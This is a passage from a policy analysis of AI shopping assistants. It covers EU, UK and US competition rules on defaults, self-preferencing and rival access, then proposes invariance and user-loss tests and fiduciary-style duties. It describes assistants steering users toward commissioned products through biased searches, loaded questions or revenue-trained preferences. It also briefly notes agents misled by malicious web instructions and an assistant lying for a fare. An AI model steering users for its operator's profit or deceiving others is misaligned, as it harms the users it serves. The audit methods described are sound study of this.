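The best argument against defaults is that they deprive rivals of scale. That argument is weaker for language models themselves, which companies can train largely on public web pages. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%, even though Google had far more search data and controlled Android. Judge Mehta accepted that language models had reduced the need for user data in search, but he didn't think they had eliminated it.

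Scale probably matters more for shopping than for general conversation. An assistant with many customers gathers data on which products people return and reorder. Retailers also have more reason to connect their catalogues to it. A small battery shop may have time to connect to only one or two assistants, and it will choose the ones its customers use. If the default assistant brings in most of the quick purchases, rivals could end up with worse catalogues even if their models are just as good.

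A plaintiff in the United States would still have to prove monopoly power. That would be difficult in a market for all chatbots, where the leading product became popular without being the default on phones. A claim based on control of phones or app stores, or on a narrower market for assistants that can act inside other apps, might be easier. No court has yet decided which of these markets matters for a default assistant.

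Winning in court might not change what users hear, either. Mehta refused to stop Google from favouring its own products because nobody had shown in this case that doing so was illegal. He also noted that Meta, Microsoft and xAI promote their AI through their own products. Google can therefore make Gemini the default on its Pixel phones, and the judgment does not require Gemini's answers to treat Google's services and a competitor's equally.

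## What rules cover self-preferencing and access for rival assistants?

Judge Mehta didn't stop Google from favouring its own products, but EU law restricts self-preferencing and Britain now has its own rule. Other rules and disputes concern access, such as whether a rival assistant can listen for a wake word, appear on a choice screen or enter a shop.

### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price comparison service in search results. Google showed its own comparison results in a box with pictures at the top of the search page. Its ranking software pushed rival sites down so far that even the best-placed one appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024, almost 14 years after the Commission opened its investigation.

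The Court said that a dominant company doesn't break competition law merely by treating its own product better than a rival's. Google's self-preferencing broke the law because comparison sites got much of their traffic from Google and couldn't easily replace it, and because people mostly clicked on the first few results. A regulator using this law against an assistant would have to prove similar facts about assistants.

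### A general rule for gatekeepers

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and it has to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. This makes the regulator's job easier because the Commission doesn't need to show that rivals lost business.

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in Google Search. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google placed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results at the top of the page or gave them better visuals and filters than similar services from other companies. The rest of the €890 million in fines was for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside Google's app store.

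Google had 60 days to start treating other companies' services fairly compared with its own, or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. It had already begun testing new layouts for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission called substantial progress. The investigation took 28 months, much less time than the Shopping case. The fine is small for Google, equal to roughly a week of its 2021 payments to partners for search defaults.

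The decision left open how the rule applies to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Google has made proposals for both, and the Commission said talks would continue.

The DMA's definition of ranking includes the prominence a virtual assistant gives to a product, even if the assistant presents only one result. But the self-preferencing rule applies only to services the Commission has designated, and none of the Google services it designated in September 2023 was an assistant. Google's search engine therefore has to treat a rival hotel service fairly, while Gemini's app would have the same duty only if the Commission designated it too.

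The rule also protects competing businesses more directly than it protects users. Farronato and colleagues estimate, for instance, that ending Amazon's ranking advantage would leave shoppers very slightly worse off. If a gatekeeper promoted whichever outside seller paid it most, it wouldn't be favouring its own product, so the Commission would have to rely on the vaguer requirement that ranking be fair.

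### Britain and the United States

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) imposed a fair-ranking requirement on Google on 17 June. When the CMA proposed it in January, it said Google would have to demonstrate that it ranks results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. This puts the burden of proof on Google, which can see what its AI answers left out.

The main American case on ranking is *FTC v. Amazon*. The Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online retail. Much of the case concerns the prices sellers charge elsewhere, but two allegations are about search results. The FTC says Amazon fills them with ads less relevant than the results they replace. It also says Amazon favours its own products over ones it knows to be better.

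Amazon denies breaking the law, and the court has scheduled the trial for February 2027. The second allegation is stronger than what the studies of Amazon's rankings could show, because the researchers had to infer product quality from evidence such as prices and reviews. Amazon's internal records could show what the company believed about the products.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content, wider risks to society and transparency online. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties under this law. They must assess the risks they create, pay for a yearly independent audit, keep a public archive of their ads and give approved researchers data for studying those risks. The duties begin four months after the company receives notice,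 so around the end of the year.

None of this forbids OpenAI from favouring one product over another. But the ad archive would show who advertises in ChatGPT, and researchers could compare those advertisers with the products ChatGPT recommends to start checking OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers.

The French competition authority also issued an opinion on conversational agents in July 2026. Such opinions can recommend new rules or lead to investigations, but they don't bind companies.

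### Opening Android to other assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let other assistants use the Android functions it reserves for Gemini. It acted under a part of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) that requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to a phone's features as their own services have. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes 11 features in four groups.

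| Group | Features | What a rival assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a request | Long press on the home button; always-on wake-word detection | Open when the user holds the button or says its name, even with the screen off |
| Understanding the situation | Central store of app data; context-aware suggestions; live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data | Find a flight number in an email, or answer a question about what is on the screen |
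| Acting | Built-in links to other apps; screen automation; control of system settings | Send a message, or order dinner through a delivery app |
| Running on the phone | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; background operation | Work faster, without a connection, and while the user does something else |

Screen automation may be the most important feature for shopping. The assistant opens an app in a separate, virtual window and operates it as a person would, so it could order batteries from a small shop's app even if the shop had never built a connection to that assistant. Built-in connections are probably more reliable, but they work only for tasks that an app's developer has chosen to support.

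Google has to provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and can't reserve the features for the default assistant. Phone makers may still preset an assistant and take money for doing so, but the order removes many of the advantages of being the default.

If Google complies fully, a paid trial like the one with Bing could also show whether people prefer Gemini itself or only the functions Google now reserves for it.

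Google must make the changes in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, and 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. A user could then ask one assistant for a timer and another for batteries without touching the phone. The 2028 date applies only to this simultaneous listening, though some accounts give it for wake words in general.

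### What the Commission softened

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, compares the order with the draft that the Commission published in April. The draft set deadlines in early 2027. It also required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, while the final order guarantees a public version only of the last report on each feature. The final order no longer treats proactive suggestions as a separate feature, though the Commission's description of context-aware suggestions includes much of the same functionality.

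The biggest change lets Google require certification for five features: the central data store, context-aware suggestions, links to other apps, screen automation and control of system settings. A rival assistant needs most of these to be more than a chatbot with a wake word. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, when it must also start taking applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.

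The Commission says that independent organisations as well as Google will certify assistants, and that the conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory. But *Keeping the Gate* points out that Google approves those organisations, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. In an earlier order about Apple's iPhones, the Commission said that a gatekeeper couldn't have discretion over who benefits from access.

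Some kind of check is reasonable, because an assistant that can read a person's messages and operate their apps could steal information or spend money. Even one built in good faith could do so by mistake after reading malicious instructions on a web page. But Google would be judging its competitors. One condition is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An independent certifier chosen by the Commission could have provided the same protection without this conflict of interest.

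The commentary also criticises the final order for making technical duties vaguer than in the draft. For several features, the draft told Google to provide an API, which other developers could test. The final order more often requires Google to provide an ability and lets it choose the method. Google could then find a better design, but a rival that gets slow or unreliable access will find it harder to prove that Google hasn't complied.

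### Google's challenge

Google has challenged the order at the EU's General Court, along with a second order, issued the same day, on sharing search data. Google says the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An EU order stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it, so for now Google has to keep preparing to comply.

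The search-data order requires Google to share anonymised data from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that offer search can apply for the data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The data could help a rival assistant find more products, as the American data remedies might.

Google's best-known privacy argument is about this second order. Google's Oliver Bethell says that people search for help with medical and relationship problems, and that sharing those queries without adequate safeguards could cause "irreversible harm" (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). The concern is serious, since a query can identify the person who typed it even after Google removes their name. The Commission does require several layers of anonymisation and lets Google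 assess the risks of sharing data with a particular company, and it can tighten the rules later.

The argument is weaker against the Android order, under which users would decide which assistant could use which feature. They already have to decide similarly whether to trust Gemini. Consent isn't a complete safeguard, because people often approve requests without reading them, but that justifies good certification rather than reserving the features for Google.

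Google also argues Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Anyone can install ChatGPT on an Android phone, but that doesn't resolve the Commission's objection about the reserved functions.

### Chatbots on the British choice screen

On 23 September 2026, Britain's CMA proposed that Google show a choice screen for search services on new Android phones and in Chrome. The options would include AI assistants that meet certain search, technical and security criteria. Users would see a prompt to choose again every year. The CMA published companies' replies on 26 October.

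Google says assistants fall outside the search services that the CMA can regulate, and that including them on choice screens could push rival search engines off and send fewer readers to publishers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The first objection has some basis, because the CMA left out the Gemini app when it designated Google's search services in October 2025. But the designation does cover AI Mode, which does much the same job as ChatGPT when someone asks it to look something up. A choice screen without assistants would leave out the products people are most likely to want instead of Google.

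OpenAI supports the idea but doesn't want Google to decide which assistants qualify. Under the draft, Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. OpenAI asks for clearer criteria and timely supervision. Certification on Android raises the same problem, because there too Google would judge companies that want to take its users.

DuckDuckGo objects to how the screen would fill its 12 places. If more than 12 services qualify, the five most popular are always there, and a draw decides the other seven places. With n qualifying services, one outside the top five appears with probability

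P(appears) = 7 / (n − 5)

If 25 qualify, that is 7/20, or 35%. People could still open a longer list, though few probably would.

For the first six months, Google would measure popularity by something like downloads from its app store. DuckDuckGo says this favours large AI apps, which people also download to write emails or make pictures. It reports that the share of people choosing it in France tripled after it reached the top five there. The figure is from DuckDuckGo's own data, and part of the increase could be due to whatever had already made it more popular.

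Rijo (2026), in *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*, describes two more complaints. DuckDuckGo estimates that 30 million Android phones already in use would never show the full screen. The other complaint is that the yearly choice, which users couldn't skip in the CMA's January draft, is now a notification they can dismiss. Someone who never thinks about their search engine is likely to dismiss it, so the change weakens the proposal for the people a choice screen could help most.

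The Knight-Georgetown Institute told the CMA that choice screens and similar measures had not been enough on their own to change European markets (KGI, 2026). The measured effects on Google's share have been small. Adding assistants to the screens might lead to a different result, because far more people already know and like ChatGPT than had ever tried Bing. The screens could also end up mainly helping OpenAI, which needs little help.

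On 5 November the CMA was still analysing the replies (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*). It expects to decide by the end of the year. The choice concerns search, so even if the rule goes ahead, it wouldn't by itself give the chosen assistant the powers covered by the EU's Android order, such as acting inside other apps.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

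A platform can also shut assistants out altogether. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), the EU's competition chief recalled that people used to be able to chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. These assistants used the connection businesses use to talk to their customers. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, introduced a policy that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from that connection, leaving only Meta AI.

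Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in March 2026 for a fee. The Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission argued that competition could disappear before it reached a final decision. It had used its current power to issue a temporary order during an antitrust investigation only once before.

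Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It complained that OpenAI and other huge companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Meta has a point about fairness, since long conversations with a chatbot presumably use its servers too. A fee based on Meta's costs would have addressed that, but the Commission found that competitors couldn't sustain the fee Meta charged.

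The full decision appeared in October. It rejects Meta's arguments that assistants don't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. ChatGPT can survive without WhatsApp because it has a billion users, but a small assistant that few people would install as a separate app is in a much weaker position. The order can last until June 2029, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

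### Agents in Amazon's store

A shop can also refuse access to an agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that Comet broke its terms, worsened the shopping experience and put customers' privacy at risk, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

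Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's store. A federal appeals court put that order on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August. It was the first appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

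The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool. They also thought that keeping the ban would hold back a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The ruling depends on how Comet works, and *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted its limits. The ruling might not help an agent that runs on its operator's own servers and visits shops without the user's browser.

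The case continues in the lower court. Perplexity's success so far means that its assistant probably isn't breaking a hacking law when it shops on Amazon at a customer's request. But the ruling doesn't give the assistant a right of access or require Amazon to design its site so that agents can use it. It also doesn't settle whether Amazon could enforce its terms in other ways.

Shops have good reason to be careful about agents, because a badly designed one could order the wrong item and leave the shop to handle the return. Amazon also has a commercial reason, because an outside agent doesn't look at Amazon's ads the way a person does and competes with Alexa for Shopping. Meanwhile, Amazon's own Buy for Me feature places orders at other companies' shops.

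A refusal removes options, whatever the reason for it. Suppose that for 30% of requests, the best pack of batteries is sold only at Amazon. An agent that can't enter the store will find the user's best option at most 70% of the time, even if it is completely loyal and chooses perfectly among the packs it sees. The user couldn't tell this from steering unless the agent said it couldn't check Amazon.

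### Which stage each rule covers

The rules cover different steps between a request and a purchase, and most of them are still unsettled.

| Rule or case | Stage it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU order on Android | Which assistant takes the request, and what it can find and do | Binding; Google has challenged it |
| British choice screen | Which service takes a search request | Proposal |
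| EU order on WhatsApp | Which assistant takes the request | Binding during the investigation |
| EU order on search data | What the assistant finds | Sharing starts in January 2027; Google has challenged it |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | What the agent finds and can buy | Temporary ban cancelled; case continues |
| DMA ranking rule | What Google Search selects and presents | Google fined; talks continue on AI answers |
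| British fair-ranking rule | What Google Search selects and presents | Imposed in June 2026 |
| *FTC v. Amazon* | What Amazon's store selects and presents | Trial scheduled for February 2027 |

The access rules change which assistant answers, but they don't affect what that assistant recommends. Suppose, hypothetically, that the default assistant steers users in 30% of requests and that better access moves a fifth of all requests to a rival. If the rival steers users in 10% of requests, the overall rate falls to 26%. If it steers them in 40%, the overall rate rises to 32%. Users would benefit from a rival that steers less, but an Android order or a choice screen admits both kinds.

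The ranking rules address recommendations more directly, but they currently apply to search engines. Even if regulators extended them to assistants, they might not cover every kind of steering. An assistant can ask a biased question that eliminates some options, as in Li's headphones example, and then rank the remaining ones fairly.

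## What does alignment to the user require when the operator profits?

Alignment to the user could mean that an assistant does what the user asked, recommends what the user would choose if fully informed, owes the user a duty of loyalty, or discloses the operator's interest and lets the user decide. These four standards can lead to different recommendations when one option pays the operator more than another, and the rules on ranking and access don't settle which one an assistant should meet.

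### One request, four standards

In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant for "a good cheap flight" to Lisbon. The assistant finds flights A, B and C. Flight D is sold only on an airline's own website, which the assistant never searches.

| Flight | Price | Journey | Value to the user beyond the price | Commission to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $420 | Nonstop | $200 | None |
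| B | $460 | Nonstop | $160 | $50 |
| C | $350 | Two stops, one overnight | $90 | None |
| D (not found) | $390 | Nonstop | $230 | None |

A is the best flight the assistant found. B is the second best, and the only one that pays.

If the assistant only has to do what the user asked, it can recommend B. A nonstop flight for $460 is arguably both good and cheap, and nothing in the request rules out paying $40 more than necessary. This standard protects people who give precise instructions. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule removed most sponsored recommendations. But most people make vaguer requests, which give the operator more room to promote options it profits from.

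A fully informed user would choose A over B, and would choose D if "fully informed" includes flights the assistant didn't find. Most people probably want an assistant to recommend what they would choose if fully informed, but that requires knowing things the user hasn't mentioned. If A leaves at five in the morning, some people would gladly pay $40 more for B, and an operator that wants to sell B can always imagine that the user is one of them. The standard also doesn't test motives, because an assistant that always picks the flight with the highest commission meets it whenever that flight happens to be the best one.

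A duty of loyalty does concern motives. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit. They must keep their own interests out of their decisions and take reasonable care. A loyal assistant would recommend A, and care might require it to search more widely and find D. It could still recommend B if the operator gave its commission to the user, because B would then cost $410, less than A.

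Under the disclosure standard, the assistant can recommend B as long as it mentions the commission. How much this helps depends on the wording. "This flight is sponsored" leaves the user to guess what that means, while "we earn $50 on this flight, and there is a similar one for $40 less" makes the decision easy. In the e-book experiment, most people who saw ordinary labels still chose a sponsored book.

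The standards also differ when nobody loses anything. If A and B cost the same and suited the user equally well, an informed user would accept the assistant picking B for its commission. Traditional fiduciary law is stricter, and a trustee generally can't keep an unauthorised profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing. The stricter rule is defensible, even if it seems excessive, because outsiders can rarely confirm that two options were equally good, and an operator that earns a commission on one would often claim they were.

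### Changing only the operator's earnings

The invariance test checks for one kind of disloyalty without requiring any view about which flight is best. It requires that

r(u, X, π) = r(u, X, π′) for all π and π′

Here r is the recommendation, u is what the assistant knows about the user, X is the set of available options, and π lists what the operator earns from each option. An auditor would make the same request with B paying $50, then with B paying nothing, then with A paying $50. If the recommendation changes with the commission, the operator's earnings are influencing it. X should include buying nothing, because an operator paid by sellers also gains when a user books an unnecessary flight.

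Models don't always give the same answer, so the auditor has to compare how often each flight comes up. If the assistant recommends B in 20% of runs without a commission and 30% with one, the auditor needs about 290 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 runs of each. At $50 a booking, even that rise would earn the operator $1 million for every million users who accepted the recommendation.

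In symbols, Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence is a difference of the same kind:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, c is the context, and do(π) and do(∅) denote the cases with and without a commercial intervention π. The invariance test requires the difference to be zero for every product. Qiu and Mei also want outsiders to be able to tell which part of the process the intervention affected, and users to be able to discount it, opt out of it or reverse its effects.

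An assistant can pass the invariance test and still steer, because the test holds the options, the user's information and the model fixed. Money may have shaped all three beforehand:

- **Options never retrieved.** If the operator removes A before the model sees the list, the model will recommend B whatever the commission is.
- **Questions never asked.** If the assistant never asks whether the user could fly a day earlier, it won't consider a cheaper flight that day. It can also ask a biased question, as in Li's headphones example, and then answer faithfully on the basis of the reply.
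- **A preference trained in beforehand.** An operator could train a model on the conversations that earned it the most. The model might then favour B's airline even after the commission had fallen to zero.
- **Sellers excluded for not paying.** If A's airline refused to pay for a place in the catalogue, A is missing from X and the test can't reveal why.

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT, shows how easily the last of these can arise. At the launch in September 2025, OpenAI said its product results were unsponsored and unaffected by the fee merchants paid for Instant Checkout. But Fortune (2025) reported that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller.

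Both statements can be true, because the size of the fee might have had no effect even if signing up for a service that carried a fee did. An invariance test that raised the fee from 1% to 3% would not detect the effect of signing up. OpenAI had a defensible reason for considering whether a merchant had signed up, since many shoppers would rather buy in one step. The service probably affected few purchases, as The Keyword reports that OpenAI scaled it back after only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live.

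Sellers can also pay someone other than the operator. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, describes an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI shopping answers, in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. If a review site praises B because B's airline pays it, and the assistant repeats the praise, the user gets a paid promotion even though the operator earned nothing. The operator isn't steering the user in this case, so the invariance test would correctly show no effect. GetCited, which did the analysis, sells article placements, so it benefits if companies believe that such pages influence AI.

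A broader version of the test would change the operator's earnings before the assistant searches for options or asks questions. An operator could do this at modest cost by running its whole product without the commercial data. Retraining the model without any influence from past revenue would cost far more, so an auditor would probably have to examine what the training rewarded instead.

### Measuring the user's loss

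The second test compares the recommendation with the best option on the whole market:

loss = [best on the market − best found] + [best found − recommended]

If the assistant recommends B, the user loses (230 − 200) + (200 − 160) = $70. Of this, $30 comes from the search, which missed D, and $40 comes from choosing B over A. If it recommends A, the user still loses $30.

With the options fixed, the invariance test can detect only the $40, and only if the commission caused it. The loss test detects both amounts but doesn't show what caused either, since an honest assistant with a poor search engine might cost its users as much as a dishonest one with a good one. An auditor therefore needs the loss test to measure how serious the problem is, and the invariance test to find out whether the operator's earnings are part of the cause.

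The auditor also needs an outside benchmark, because the operator's records don't include flights it never searched for. For flights, the auditor has to check the airlines separately at almost the same moment, since fares change constantly. Expecting a loss of zero would be unreasonable, because searching everywhere takes time and money. A fairer comparison may be what a careful person could find in ten minutes.

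It is harder to know what each option is worth to the user. Nobody observes values like the $200 and $160 in the example, and purchases made through the assistant are a poor guide to them if people accept whatever it suggests. Researchers could give people real money and the full list of options, then let them choose without knowing what the assistant had recommended.

They could also count recommendations that are worse than another available option in some way and better in none, such as the same ticket at a higher price. This assumes only that people prefer to pay less. It would catch B, which is identical to A except for its price, but it would miss much of the harm when options differ in several ways. The count would therefore be a minimum for how often people lose out.

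### What companies have written

OpenAI's rules for its models come closer to requiring loyalty than disclosure. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override this.

In one of its examples, a user asks about upgrading from the free plan. The user is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. It may recommend a paid plan when that clearly suits the user. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, and the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention revenue in its summary of the changes.

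The rule is about the revenue of companies that provide language models, so it does not apply to a travel website. The *Model Spec* calls a business that builds on OpenAI's models a developer, and a developer's instructions outrank the user's. Developers can explicitly override the default of objectivity. ChatGPT should therefore recommend A, but a travel site using the same model could tell it to promote B, unless another OpenAI policy prevented that.

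OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. That is reasonable for restrictions users can see, but the e-book experiment suggests that few users would notice a steered recommendation and leave.

OpenAI goes further for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use system messages, OpenAI's own hidden instructions, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the *Model Spec* fully, and that the document covers the model and not the entire product. A company could therefore follow such a document fully and still supply its model with a biased list of flights.

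The advertising principles OpenAI published in January 2026 cover the product as well as the assistant's answers. The company promises that ads don't influence answers. It also says it will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan, and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), its counterpart to the *Model Spec*, uses "operator" for a business that builds on Claude, such as a travel site. Operators can restrict and adjust what Claude does, but they can't turn it against users. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight in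 its advice.

But Claude may withhold information when the business has a legitimate reason. A travel site could have Claude discuss only its partners' flights, but could not have it claim that no cheaper flight exists. Recommending B when Claude can also see A falls between these cases, and reasonable people could read the constitution either way. Neither company's document would clearly protect a travel site's user from being recommended B.

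Other large operators' published policies focus more on where ads appear. Qiu and Mei found that Google fills the ad space in and around AI Overviews from its existing campaigns and auctions. As of May, they had found no official documentation of paid advertising in the Gemini app. Meta said it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads on its other services, but it didn't disclose on its official pages whether advertisers could pay for a place in the replies. Amazon mixes sponsored products into Alexa's suggestions, which differs from the separation OpenAI promises.

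### Which promises can an outsider check?

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What requires the operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ads are labelled and separate | Whether the visible ads have labels | Whether anyone pays for an unlabelled mention |
| Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers | Whether companies appear in more answers once they start advertising | What the answers would be if OpenAI sold no ads |
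| OpenAI's models don't pursue its revenue | How they answer questions about paid plans | What their training rewarded |
| OpenAI's system messages don't compromise ChatGPT's objectivity | Very little | The messages themselves |
| Businesses can't turn Claude against users | How Claude reacts to instructions written for a test | The instructions businesses actually give it |

So far, outsiders have mostly counted ads. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, describes a preliminary American study by the search marketing company SE Ranking that used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. ChatGPT showed ads for about 26% of commercial queries, and Google's AI Mode for about 29%. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88% of advertisers weren't cited in the answer they had paid to appear beside.

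The finding that 12% of advertisers were cited is mildly reassuring, because an operator that sold mentions along with its ads would probably produce more overlap. But that figure should be compared with how often the same companies would have been cited without buying ads. If that rate were 5%, the 12% would look suspicious, and if it were 20%, advertising might even appear to reduce citations. Citation counts also miss products that an assistant recommends without citing the maker's website.

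Advertisers could run a much better test themselves. A group of sellers could toss a coin each week to decide whether to advertise in ChatGPT, then compare how often it recommended them in weeks with and without ads. This would test whether buying ads affects answers, without access to OpenAI's systems. It would not show the effect of commissions, or of a decision that OpenAI applied to every seller at all times.

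Another outside study, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. This is useful for detecting unfair targeting, but an operator could show ads to a fair mix of people and still let the ads influence the answers.

In March 2026 OpenAI said that its ad pilot had no impact on measures of consumer trust, and that people rarely dismissed the ads. Those results are relevant to whether the ads annoy people, but they provide little evidence about whether answers remain independent, since people who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the *Model Spec* as possible. Outsiders can use these to check a model's behaviour, but the scenarios don't test the catalogue and search tools that ChatGPT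 uses alongside the model.

Even a verified promise may not last. The January principles kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health during the initial test. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August, OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI had limited the original promise to the test, so it didn't break that promise, and the new rules aren't evidence that the answers have changed. But a policy that a company can revise whenever it likes offers limited protection. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards, much as she thinks happened at Facebook.

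### The case for a duty of loyalty

A legal duty would be harder for an operator to revise. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argue in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers should treat loyalty as an explicit goal, alongside aims such as fairness and transparency. People rely on AI systems for advice they might once have sought from a professional, who may have a legal duty to put the client first. An AI system can serve the company that supplies it without the user realising.

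*An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, by Owens and Law (2026) of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American policy group, applies the idea to shopping agents. They point out that a property agent can't represent both the seller, who wants the highest price, and the buyer, who wants the lowest. Their proposal would exclude B because it would require an assistant to find the cheapest flight that met the user's criteria, not the one with the biggest kickback.

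Walmart's chief executive has said that shoppers who use Sparky, the company's assistant, spend about 35% more than those who don't. This shows why retailers want such assistants, but it isn't good evidence that Sparky steers shoppers, because people with a lot to buy may be more likely to ask for help.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns the duty into a procedure for designers and auditors, who would first have to understand the context in which people use the system, then identify whose interests it should serve, and then work out what those interests are. Only then can they judge whether the system is loyal and careful. These steps can be difficult even when booking a flight. On a business trip, the traveller may want the nonstop flight while the employer paying for the trip wants the cheap one with two stops.

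*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours the developer over the user, or the user over society. For example, an assistant that lied about a grandmother's death to get a cheap bereavement fare would be loyal to the traveller but still misaligned. The word "disproportionately" leaves room for developers to benefit too, but an auditor can't determine from it how much is too much.

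Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, is developing principles for "loyalty by design" with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* proposes that agents disclose incentives, manage conflicts of interest, let people take their preferences elsewhere, and be evaluated against measurable outcomes for consumers. Measuring outcomes may be the most useful of these, because an assistant can disclose every incentive it has and still recommend the option that profits its operator.

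### Do such duties work on people?

Financial advice provides the best evidence, because brokers also earn commissions on products that customers find hard to judge. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, a type of retirement investment sold by insurers. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling the worse annuities. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. This is very roughly like a λ of 5 in the earlier ranking formula, more than enough to rank the worse battery pack first.

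In 2016 the US Department of Labor introduced a rule that would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Investors became more sensitive to expenses when buying, and insurers offered more low-expense products. A court struck down the rule in 2018, which means much of this change came from firms preparing to comply rather than from years of enforcement.

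*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares American states where court decisions impose a fiduciary duty on brokers with states where they don't. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns on deferred annuities by 0.25 percentage points, or $250 a year on $100,000.

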